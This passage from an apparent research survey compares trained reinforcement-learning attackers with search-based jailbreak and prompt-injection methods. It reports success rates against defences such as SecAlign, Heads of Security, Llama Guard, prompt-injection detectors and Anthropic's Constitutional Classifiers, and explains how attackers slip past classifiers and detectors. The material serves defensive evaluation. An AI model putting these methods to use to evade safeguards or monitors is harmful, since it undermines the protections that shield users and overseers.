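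RPO adds a passage of text to the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged. To find the passage, RPO's developers collect known attacks, generate more automatically, and search for text that makes the model refuse them. RPO isn't robustness training in the strict sense, but it is similarly fitted to a set of example attacks. The attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time, again on HarmBench.

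StruQ defends against prompt injection by putting the user's instruction and the outside data in separately marked parts of the input, and training the model to ignore any instructions in the data. In the test, an attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. The attacker succeeded in every case, although printing a phrase is a much more modest goal than getting an agent to move money or leak files.

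Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker a lot of help. It had 160 attempts at each case, split into 32 sessions of five rounds. After every attempt, it received the defended model's output and a score. The score depended partly on the probability that the defended model assigned to the attacker's target text, so a failed attempt could still score higher if it came closer. This makes it much easier to start learning against a strong defence, but it requires output probabilities that are often unavailable for commercial models. The attacker also had the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and it started from a model with no safety training.

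The researchers were deliberately generous to the attacker because they wanted to test whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because in the StruQ experiment the attacker had found a way to raise its score that had no bearing on whether the defence worked. The results are good evidence that someone with this much access can defeat all three defences. They aren't comparable with ASR@1 figures, since each session counts the best of its five attempts.

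### Attackers that have never met the defence

Yin and colleagues trained an attacker with a curriculum, using only OpenAI models, then froze it and tested it on Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive prompt injection. The attacker reached an ASR@1 of 49.0% and an ASR@10 of 87.1%. The untrained attacker never succeeded, and the benchmark's own fixed attack succeeded 3.6% of the time.

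The attacker reached an ASR@10 of 97.5% on tasks from daily life, compared with 80.0% on the GitHub tasks it had trained on, so it wasn't relying on familiar tasks. It also succeeded far more often against SecOPD than against GPT-5.6-Terra, the last model it trained against.

SecOPD, a defence built for adaptive attacks, let through about half the attempts of an attacker that had never trained against it. Yin and colleagues don't report a result for the same Qwen model without SecOPD, so it isn't clear how much the defence helped. The attacker might have succeeded nearly every time on the undefended model, in which case SecOPD roughly halved its ASR@1, or it might have done no better than it did against SecOPD.

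*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, a method that trains an attacker on an easy model and a well-defended model at the same time. The attacker earns half a point for beating one model and a full point for beating both. Wen and colleagues had found that an attacker trained only on the defended model got no reward to learn from, while one trained on the easy model first became too specialised. But partway through training on the easy model, the attacker occasionally found an attack that worked on both.

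The table shows success rates, in per cent, on 100 held-out prompt-injection cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. Meta-SecAlign is a pair of Llama models that Meta researchers defended with a version of SecAlign. OpenAI trained GPT-4o and GPT-5 to prioritise instructions by source. Every trained attacker also trained against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attacker trained against | On Meta-SecAlign-8B | On Meta-SecAlign-70B | On GPT-4o | On GPT-5 |
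|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 43 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 98 | 99 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 70 | 98 | 1 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 40 | 63 | 63 | 72 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 27 | 45 | 26 | 0 |

An attacker trained on the small Meta-SecAlign model succeeded in 99 of 100 cases against the large one, which was not used in its training. The two models belong to the same family and use the same defence, and they evidently share a weakness. The same attacker did badly against GPT-4o and never succeeded against GPT-5, so its training helped little against OpenAI's defences.

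The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time on the large Meta-SecAlign model but only 14% of the time on the small one. The attacker trained only on undefended Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 2% of the time on the large model and 43% of the time on the small one, which is built on the same Llama model. Which defended model is harder to attack depends on which model the attacker was trained on.

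A single test with a frozen attacker proves little about a model's robustness, as the results for Meta-SecAlign-70B show. Across the two studies, attackers that had never trained on this model had success rates from 0% to 99% on InjecAgent cases. The 0% came from an attacker that Shilov and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6-Luna. A developer who tested only with that attacker could have mistaken the model for a secure one.

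The defence looks even better against fixed attacks. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), applying it to Qwen3.6-27B reduced the success rate of InjecAgent's standard attacks from 22.9% to 2.3%, and of AgentDojo's from 26.7% to 2.2%. These are real improvements against attacks that don't change, but no one could have predicted the results in the table from them.

### When the adaptive attacker has nothing to learn from

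One defence, Heads of Security (HoS), has so far held up in both kinds of test. Shilov and colleagues propose it as a defence against prompt injection. It changes a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much the processing of each word draws on the words before it. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes its attention differently. HoS labels every word as trusted or untrusted and gives each head learned gates that can reduce its attention to untrusted text.

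If a head would normally give word j a weight proportional to exp(sⱼ), HoS makes the weight proportional to

σ(g) · exp(sⱼ)

where σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the head and on which labels are involved. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between the user's instruction and a planted one. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, about 91% of its attention goes to the user's instruction and 9% to the planted one. Other heads can leave their gates open, so the model can still read and summarise the untrusted text.

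Shilov and colleagues trained the gates with the SecAlign recipe and left the rest of the model unchanged. For Llama-3.3-70B, this trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. They then used RL-Hammer to train attackers on several versions of gpt-oss-20b and on GPT-5.6-Luna, and tested each attacker on all of these models. The success rates are in per cent.

| Attacker trained against | On gpt-oss-20b, undefended | On gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | On gpt-oss-20b with HoS | On GPT-5.6-Luna |
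|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, undefended | 95 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign | 97 | 85 | 10 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b with HoS | 89 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87 | 31 | 2 | 36 |

SecAlign again does much worse in the adaptive test than in the frozen ones. HoS does better in the adaptive test, which should have been the harsher one. The attacker trained on HoS succeeded against it 3% of the time, while the attacker trained on SecAlign, which had no exposure to HoS, succeeded 10% of the time.

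The likely reason, as Shilov and colleagues say, is that the attacker trained on HoS had very few successes to learn from. It beat HoS in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the attacker trained on SecAlign. A low score in an adaptive test can therefore mean either that the defence is strong or only that the attacker had too few successes to learn from, and we can't tell which from the 3%.

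Shilov and colleagues also used a search method with access to the model's weights, and had an AI system improve the method specifically against HoS. With enough computation, it beat HoS in more than half of the cases. This shows that HoS can be fooled, but it doesn't prove that a trained attacker could fool it, because the search method optimises each attack separately.

A harder test would be to train the SecAlign-trained attacker further on HoS. If its 10% success rate were the same for every case, about 57% of groups of eight attempts (the group size in the original RL-Hammer setup) would contain both a success and a failure, giving it plenty to learn from. Yin and colleagues got their attacker to start learning on GPT-5.6-Terra from a much lower success rate.

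An attacker's success against GPT-5.6-Luna can depend heavily on how it was trained. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, which used InjecAgent and an undefended gpt-oss-20b as the easy model, RL-Hammer reached 36% on Luna. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, which used AgentDyn and an undefended Llama, RL-Hammer scored zero on Luna, but a curriculum-trained attacker usually beat Luna. RL-Hammer's lower score on HoS (at most 10%, against 36% on Luna) therefore doesn't show that HoS is safer than Luna against every trained attacker.

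The choice of algorithm also matters when successes are rare. *PISmith* (2026) introduced the algorithm that Yin and colleagues used throughout their curriculum. It gives extra weight to rare successes and rewards varied output when the attacker's success rate falls below a threshold, which makes the attacker less likely to settle on a failing approach. On InjecAgent, PISmith reached an ASR@1 of 95% against GPT-5-nano, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer.

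How long the attacker trains also matters. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a defence that trains agents on their own past failures, and gives one case in which an RL-Hammer attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B without the defence but failed with it. The attacker had trained for 20 passes through the data, half as many as Wen and colleagues used. One case after such a short run is very weak evidence that the defence works.

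### Training on the attacker's own successes

The largest fall in a jailbreak success rate comes from a defence that He and colleagues built with TRACE, their own attacker. They used the trained attacker on 5,000 harmful requests and collected 4,464 successful conversations. From these they took about 7,000 replies and wrote a safer version of each. The safer version was a refusal if the original reply was harmful, and a less revealing answer if the original was harmless in itself but had helped the attack succeed later. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to prefer the safer replies.

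The TRACE attacker's ASR@1 fell from 87.84% on the original model to 9.43% on the defended one. How to interpret this drop depends on whether the attacker was retrained against the defended model. He et al. describe in detail how they built the defence but don't mention retraining the attacker. The 87.84% also exactly matches the HarmBench score of the attacker they had trained on the undefended Qwen. They therefore probably used the same frozen attacker on both models.

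On that reading, the test favours the defence, because the model had trained on this attacker's successes and the attacker hadn't trained on the new model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 have the same limitation. The result shows that a model can learn to resist an attacker whose methods it has seen, and that the protection extends to requests outside the set used to build the defence. It doesn't show how long the protection would last.

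The 9.43% success rate would be much stronger evidence for the defence if the attacker had been retrained against it, because it would then be the best that TRACE could do after adapting. A success rate of about 9% is enough to get training started, and retraining would take little compute, since the original training on Qwen took roughly four hours on four GPUs.

He and colleagues also compared their defence with SafeMT, which is built from ActorAttack conversations, and MUSE-D, which is built from MUSE-A conversations. ActorAttack and MUSE-A are multi-turn attacks that direct GPT-4o through a planned procedure without training it. The table gives the success rate of each attack, in per cent, on Qwen2.5-7B with each defence.

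| Defence | Built from | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 |
| SafeMT | ActorAttack | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 |
| MUSE-D | MUSE-A | 30.8 | 6.3 | 50.9 |
| TRACE-based | TRACE | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 |

The TRACE results for SafeMT and MUSE-D are the proper transfer tests here, since neither the attacker nor the defence had trained on the other. The attacker kept about a third of its success against SafeMT and well over half against MUSE-D. These defences helped, but a trained attacker they weren't built to resist still succeeded far more often than the attacks they were built to resist.

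Training on a strong attacker seems to protect against some others. The TRACE-based defence stopped MUSE-A more often than MUSE-D did, even though MUSE-D was built from MUSE-A's conversations. But it was much less effective than SafeMT against ActorAttack. The defence didn't obviously damage the model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 86.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on two tests of general and scientific knowledge stayed about the same or rose slightly.

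### What defenders can say in reply

Defenders can object that most of the defences above trained on a fixed collection of attacks. If S is the success rate, θ the weights of the model and D the collection, this kind of training looks for

min over θ of the average of S(p, θ) for attacks p in D

and has no reason to care about attacks outside D. Co-training, as in GPT-Red's self-play, lets the attacker's weights φ change as well, and looks for

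min over θ of max over φ of S(φ, θ)

so the model has to resist the best attack that the attacker can find at every stage, and not just the ones somebody collected beforehand.

Nasr and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that in image recognition, training on ready-made attacks failed quickly against adaptive ones, and that only generating new attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness. Even then, this protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. Researchers can define a kind of image attack precisely, for example as any change to the pixels below a certain size, but nobody has a comparable definition for everything a person might write to a language model.

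Data Sentinel, the fourth defence that they attacked with reinforcement learning, shows the risk of relying on a min–max objective alone. It guards against prompt injection with a separate detector model, which has to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspicious text. If the detector can't, the text has presumably taken control of it. Its developers trained the detector with a min–max objective of the kind above so that it would catch adaptive attacks. The trained attacker got past the detector in every case, while also making the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. The attacker's early attempts all failed, so a test using a copy frozen at the start of training would have made Data Sentinel look excellent. As training continued, the attacker found a few partial successes and rapidly improved on them.

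Co-training may still be the best option, but it has to include a strong enough attacker. The attacker used in training won't find every weakness, as the results on GPT-5.6 showed.

A defence can also be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it, because it makes attacks harder. The search attack with access to the weights needed about three times as much computation to reach 50% success on HoS as on the undefended gpt-oss-20b, but SecAlign made almost no difference to the computation required. There is also some evidence that query limits make attacks harder. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trains an attacker with far fewer queries and less access than RL-Hammer assumes, and reached 21.88% success on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where ready-made templates failed completely. That is still a serious failure rate for a model that handles someone's email, but it is far below 82% or 99%.

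SecAlign also made Llama-3.3-70B much worse at ordinary work, which may deter people from using the defence. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 56.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly without either defence, 54.8% with HoS, and only 16.1% with SecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day, despite the computing required. This seems right for a model that guards something valuable, but less so for one that mostly faces casual misuse.

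When a defense makes a model harder to attack, a search attack has to do the extra work for every new case, while a trained attacker does most of it once, during training. If the attacker then transfers to other defended models, the extra work hardly protects them. Someone could train on the small Meta-SecAlign model at home and succeed 99% of the time on the large one. RL-Hammer beat GPT-5 72% of the time after training on it, but no attacker trained only on other models succeeded more than 1% of the time. Anyone who wanted to break GPT-5 this way therefore had to send OpenAI many failed attacks first, which at least gave the company a chance to notice.

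## Do safety classifiers stop a trained attacker?

Unlike robustness training, which changes the target model, a safety classifier is a second model that checks the target's inputs or outputs. An input classifier reads the prompt and can block it before the target answers. An output classifier reads the answer and can withhold it, or cut it off partway if it checks the text as the target writes it. Classifiers that look for prompt injections, usually called detectors, read the web pages, emails and other material that an agent takes in.

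To jailbreak a model guarded by a safety classifier, a prompt has to get past the classifier and also make the model misbehave. An attacker that transfers well to an unfamiliar model may still fail because it has learned nothing about the classifier.

### Why the two rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose 60% of an attacker's prompts would work on the unguarded target and 20% get past the input classifier. If the two events were independent, 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of prompts would do both. In general,

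P(pass and work) = P(pass) × P(work | pass)

where the last term is the success rate among the prompts that pass. That rate doesn't have to be 60%. If only a quarter of the passing prompts work, the overall success rate is 5%, and if nine in ten work, it is 18%. Knowing only the 60% and the 20%, we can't rule out anything between 0% and 20%.

The true figure is lower than 12% when the features that make a prompt effective also make it easier to detect. *PISmith* gives an example from prompt injection. On an undefended four-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fixed template that combines several known tricks succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 63% for a plain instruction. With a detector in place, the plain instruction succeeded more often than the template: 27% versus 22% with PIGuard, 30% versus 25% with PromptGuard, and 26% versus 12% with Data Sentinel.

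Disguising a jailbreak to get it past a classifier can also make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic measured this with two attack strategies that hide both the request and the answer. They applied both to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% with one strategy and 49% with the other. The gap between the two strategies worried the researchers because it suggests that people could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

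The true figure is higher than 12% when the classifier and the target miss the same harmful prompts, which may happen because both were trained on similar examples of harmful requests. Nasr and colleagues found that many injections that evaded detectors were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user's instruction.

Reinforcement learning can change how passing the classifier and jailbreaking the target are related. If the attacker is rewarded only when a prompt does both, training favours such prompts, even if they were rare at first. A 12% success rate is high enough for training to start, but a strict classifier can bring back the cold-start problem by making rewards too rare to learn from. The attacker also learns less from each blocked prompt, because the block hides whether the target would have complied.

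Output classifiers make jailbreak success harder to measure, because the classifier and the judge both assess much the same thing, whether an answer is harmful. If one model did both jobs with the same threshold, the classifier would block every answer that the judge counts as harmful, and the success rate would always be zero. Every measured success against an output classifier is therefore an answer that the judge rated harmful and the classifier did not.

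### Prompt-injection detectors

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors on AgentDojo using a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrites earlier attempts, and a public competition for human attackers. They did not test the detectors against their trained attacker. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision, which indicated how close a blocked prompt had come to passing. The table shows the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

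| Detector | Fixed attack | Search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search beat it in 71% of cases. It was still the most resistant of the four detectors. When GPT-5 Mini was the target, the search succeeded in 49% of cases with PIGuard, compared with 75% without a detector. But PIGuard and Protect AI also cut the ordinary work the agent completed almost in half. PromptGuard reduced that work only slightly, but it gave little protection.

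People also got hundreds of injections past the detectors. On one Gemini 2.5 Flash challenge, 23.8% of their submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard can't plausibly have made the same injections more effective, so the difference probably comes from who submitted them and how much practice they had. These success rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a detector helps.

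These results show that an adaptive attack can find weaknesses in the four detectors. They don't show how often a trained attacker would find those weaknesses, or whether an attacker trained against other targets could exploit them without further training. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning against only one detector, Data Sentinel, and their attacker learned to bypass it every time.

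Wen and colleagues come closer to a transfer test with RL-Hammer, their prompt-injection attacker. Its attacks evaded three of the four detectors they tested, although it had not been rewarded for evading detection. When they added detection to the reward, the attacker evaded all four and remained highly effective against its targets.

The immediate failure of three detectors is evidence of transfer, since the attacker had not been rewarded for avoiding them. Its injections may have evaded the detectors partly because they read like ordinary prose. Some filters flag text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which catches the strings of odd characters that certain search methods produce. RL-Hammer's attacker starts out as a language model and keeps writing fluent sentences, so such a filter has little to detect. The result for all four detectors comes from an adaptive attack,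 because the attacker had by then trained on their outputs.

*PISmith* also used a trained attacker against PIGuard, PromptGuard and Data Sentinel, along with four defences that aren't detectors. None of the seven resisted the attacker without reducing the model's performance on ordinary tasks. The model completed 74% of its tasks with no defence, 72% with PIGuard, 66% with PromptGuard and 55% with Data Sentinel. In general, the defences that reduced task completion the least were the easiest to beat, because the stricter ones also blocked harmless material.

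PIGuard lowered task performance by 2 percentage points in these experiments and by 35 in the AgentDojo table above. These experiments mostly involve answering questions and summarising documents, while in AgentDojo an agent reads messages and takes actions. What an agent reads often contains legitimate instructions, which may be why PIGuard blocked so much more of it. A developer can't assume that a detector's false-alarm rate in one setting will hold in another.

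### An attacker trained only on a classifier

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order by training a jailbreak attacker against a safety classifier and then testing it on chat models it had never trained against. The classifier was Meta's Llama Guard 4, which anyone can download, so training required no queries to the chat models.

Chen and colleagues' attacker replaces a few words in an existing request instead of writing a whole prompt. It is a small model built on BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words. They trained only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, on 16,776 prompts collected from the internet. The reward was the drop in Llama Guard's confidence in the prompt's correct safety label. A fall from 90% to 60%, for example, earned a reward of 0.3. The attacker could therefore learn even when Llama Guard still labeled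 the prompt correctly.

The attacker's weights stayed frozen during the test, but a search tried its suggested replacements on the chat model one after another, using 17 to 34 queries per request on average. Llama Guard or another safety classifier, OpenAI's Moderation API, then judged the replies. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that produced a reply judged unsafe. PAIR is a search method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

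| Target | Judge | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Moderation API | 14.7% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 84.5% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Moderation API | 38.5% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 2.3% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Moderation API | 15.6% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

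This is policy transfer from a classifier to chat models, with some help from feedback during the attack. The trained attacker beat the untrained one in all six rows, but usually by 5 points or less. The standard errors of the trained attacker's success rates are between 2.6 and 4.9 points, so only the 19.5-point gain on GPT-3.5-Turbo is clearly larger than chance would explain. Most of the success in the other rows comes from the search, which the untrained attacker also used.

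The test also sets a low bar for success. Chen and colleagues cut off each reply after 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, so a reply could count as unsafe without giving much help. They don't report how often the models answered the original requests, which matters most for GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model with weak safeguards.

In *RL-ATTACK*, training the attacker to fool Llama Guard made it slightly better at jailbreaking chat models, as one would expect if classifiers and chat models share some weaknesses. The effect seems weak, particularly on GPT-5.4-mini, the newest of the three chat models.

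The study used Llama Guard and the Moderation API only to judge the targets' replies. No classifier blocked prompts or replies, so the study doesn't show that the attacker can jailbreak a model protected by one. If Llama Guard had filtered the targets' output at the same threshold, it would have blocked every reply it judged unsafe, and the success rates in its three rows would all have been zero.

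### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers have the most published human testing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that guards a model with an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful and permitted kinds of content, then used it to generate training examples. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise it and generate new examples. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and the input classifier also screens for attempts to get around the output classifier.

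This system went through thousands of hours of red teaming. It refused 0.38% of the queries in real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They also found ways past a later implementation of the same design by hiding harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed more compute, so they added a lighter classifier to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the lighter classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

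Cunningham and colleagues asked human red-teamers to find one strategy that would make the guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a strategy as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk strategies found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (two classifiers = 100) |
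|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk strategy, which took 30 hours to find, and no strategy that worked on all eight questions. The system refuses about one query in 2,000 and costs far less to run than the earlier versions.

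The evidence that it is also more robust is weaker, because the counts are small. If people had found high-risk strategies at the same rate as against the two-classifier system, the expected number in 198,000 attempts would be 3.7. If the discoveries were independent, the chance of finding one or none at that rate would be about 12%. The bounties, questions and guarded models also changed between some of the tests.

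Combining the probe with the external classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, a system that blocks whatever either one flags will miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

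The probe may also make transfer harder because it depends on the internal activations of a Claude model whose weights are private. An outsider can train an attacker locally against Llama Guard, but to attack the probe they would have to train against a substitute and hope that the probe had similar weaknesses.

We can't predict from human red teaming how well a trained attacker would do. People found high-risk strategies at a rate of one per 198,000 attempts. An attacker rewarded only for such strategies would learn almost nothing if it succeeded that rarely. The classifiers presumably let through answers to single questions more often, but the published counts don't include them.

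Persistent experts can beat such systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found strategies that beat the two-stage system across questions. The UK AI Security Institute has reported a successful automated attack on deployed classifiers.

### Limits that benchmarks leave out

A company that runs a classifier can block a prompt and also record who sent it, investigate the account and close it. Chen and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro out of their experiments because, they said, even a handful of prompts that break the rules could get an account suspended.

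Suspensions could be a serious obstacle to training. If a classifier flagged 80% of an untrained attacker's prompts and the company closed an account at the fifth flag, an account would last 6.25 queries on average, which isn't enough for one group of eight attempts. By contrast, the search of Nasr and colleagues could make up to 800 queries per case, and Anthropic's red-teamers made hundreds of thousands of attempts with the company's permission. Success rates from such tests show what an attacker can do when nobody closes the account. A real attacker might use many accounts or find prompts that the classifier doesn't flag, so suspensions make an attack harder but don't rule it out.

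An attacker that transfers would avoid much of this cost. None of the studies discussed here tests a frozen attacker, trained with reinforcement learning on other systems, against a commercial model with its classifiers switched on. The closest result is RL-Hammer's success against three detectors, but it concerns prompt injection. *RL-ATTACK* tested targets that had no classifier guarding them, and OpenAI switched off the classifiers in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra.

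## How do trained attackers compare with search methods in success and queries?

A trained attacker makes most of its queries during training, while a search-based attack has no training phase and runs a new search for each test case. Which method uses fewer queries depends on the number of test cases and on whether the total includes training queries, which most published comparisons leave out.

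### The search methods

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs the target's weights to estimate which changes to a short string of tokens would make a harmful answer more likely. It then tests a batch of candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. The other methods can work from the target's replies alone. In PAIR, a language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. TAP follows several lines of revision at once and drops the weak ones. AutoDAN-Turbo keeps a library of strategies that have worked and reuses them on later requests. Best-of-N sampling generates N independent prompts and counts the case as a success if any of them works.

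In scripted multi-turn methods, a language model follows a planned procedure over several messages. Examples include ActorAttack, MUSE-A, Crescendo and X-Teaming. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, while X-Teaming divides planning, writing and checking among several models.

### TRACE against the search methods

He and colleagues ran six of these methods against the three open models on which they trained TRACE. The table gives ASR@1 in per cent, averaged over their three benchmarks, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge.

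| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.8 | 26.4 | 4.2 | 20.14 |
| MUSE-A | 44.5 | 15.6 | 5.1 | 21.72 |
| Crescendo | 55.8 | 21.7 | 8.5 | 28.68 |
| ActorAttack | 37.3 | 37.0 | 35.4 | 36.57 |
| X-Teaming | 44.5 | 35.6 | 35.1 | 38.40 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 71.2 | 47.5 | 3.9 | 40.87 |
| TRACE's model before training | 43.0 | 23.2 | 20.8 | 29.01 |
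| TROJail | 78.8 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 69.97 |
| TRACE, trained on the same target | 90.9 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 84.96 |
| TRACE, trained on Llama and gpt-oss | 89.6 | 87.4 | 84.3 | 87.10 |

The two-target TRACE attacker succeeds more than twice as often as AutoDAN-Turbo, the best search method. The difference is greatest on gpt-oss-20b, where four of the six search methods have success rates below 10%.

Part of TRACE's lead comes from the format of its attack, a conversation with the target of up to five messages. Before any training, the same three-billion-parameter model averages a 29% success rate. That is higher than PAIR and MUSE-A and level with Crescendo, although MUSE-A and Crescendo used the much larger GPT-4o to write their attacks. Training raises TRACE's average by 56 percentage points.

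Repeated sampling is another strong baseline. With three tries per request, the untrained model succeeds on 53% of requests on average, more than any search method in the table achieved with one try. The query budgets aren't equal, since the untrained model can use up to fifteen messages per request. But repeated sampling needs no training, library or script, so a new method should outperform it before anyone credits the method's design. He and colleagues cite an earlier argument that some multi-turn attacks gain little over resampling a single message.

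The search methods also ran on short budgets. He and colleagues adjusted the single-message methods to make roughly as many target calls as the others. PAIR got five rounds, with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as the writer, whereas the paper that introduced it describes jailbreaks "in twenty queries". AutoDAN-Turbo got one warm-up round to build its library, and X-Teaming got one strategy per request. Equal budgets make the efficiency comparison fair, but they don't show how well each method could do with a larger budget. Short budgets probably hurt methods that accumulate strategies over time the most.

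When He and colleagues varied the message limit, TRACE's success rate on gpt-oss-20b passed 80% within four messages, while the scripted methods they tested stayed far lower even with a higher limit. They also plotted ASR@1 against the average number of target calls. TRACE had the highest ASR@1 on all three targets, even though some of the other methods made many more calls per case. Neither plot includes the calls that TRACE made during training.

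The attackers in the table had also trained on the targets they faced, except for the two-target attacker on Qwen. On an unfamiliar target, a trained attacker can succeed less often than a search method. Against Llama, the TRACE attacker trained on Qwen succeeded on 41.3% of requests, below AutoDAN-Turbo's 47.5%, while the one trained on gpt-oss reached 57.4%.

### An earlier comparison: RLbreaker

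A simpler reinforcement-learning attacker had already beaten search. *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLbreaker, which trains a small classifier instead of a language model. The classifier takes a numerical summary of the current prompt and picks one of five kinds of edit, such as shortening or rephrasing, which GPT-3.5-Turbo then carries out. In training, the reward is based on how similar the target's answer is to an answer to the same question from a model without safety training. At test time, GPT-4 decides whether the attack has worked.

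The table shows the percentage of AdvBench test questions on which each method succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 74.1 | 52.5 | 100 | 36.9 |
| AutoDAN | 45.9 | 14.7 | 67.5 | not run |
| GPTFuzzer | 45.0 | 15.0 | 56.9 | 10.3 |
| GCG | 50.3 | 6.6 | 11.9 | not run |
| Cipher | 33.1 | 10.9 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
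| PAIR | 31.9 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 9.1 |

AutoDAN (a different method from AutoDAN-Turbo) and GPTFuzzer are genetic searches, which alter and recombine prompts and keep the better ones. Cipher sends the request in encoded form.

The most informative comparison is with GPTFuzzer, which picks its edits at random. RLbreaker takes its edits from GPTFuzzer, and the main difference is that it picks among them with a trained classifier. On Llama-2-70B, GPTFuzzer's success rate was 15.0% and RLbreaker's was 52.5%. When Chen and colleagues replaced RLbreaker's classifier with random choice, its success rate fell notably. It also fell when they used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to choose the edits.

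They capped each method at 10,000 target queries in total. For RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer the cap covered training as well as testing, so this is one of the few comparisons to count an attacker's training queries. But the methods didn't use the allowance equally. RLbreaker could start from as many as 1,000 different prompts on one question and edit each up to five times. PAIR ran three conversations of five rounds per question, so it would have used fewer than 4,700 queries even if it had failed on all of the 312 or so test questions. If "batch size" means the same here as in GCG's standard setup, which tests 512 candidates at each step, GCG tested only four or eight, so its 6.6% on Llama-2-70B is weak evidence of how well gradient search works at its usual scale.

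Chen and colleagues also tested their trained classifiers on new targets. RLbreaker beat AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and PAIR in four of the six pairings of source and target. After training on Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 75.0% of questions against Vicuna-7B, compared with 67.8% for PAIR, the next best. After training on Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on only 20.0% against Llama-2-7B, slightly below AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer and far below the 74.1% it reached when trained on Llama-2-7B itself. The attacker trained on the easier model thus lost its advantage over genetic search on the harder one, much as the Qwen-trained TRACE attacker fell behind AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama.

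### How the judge can change the winner

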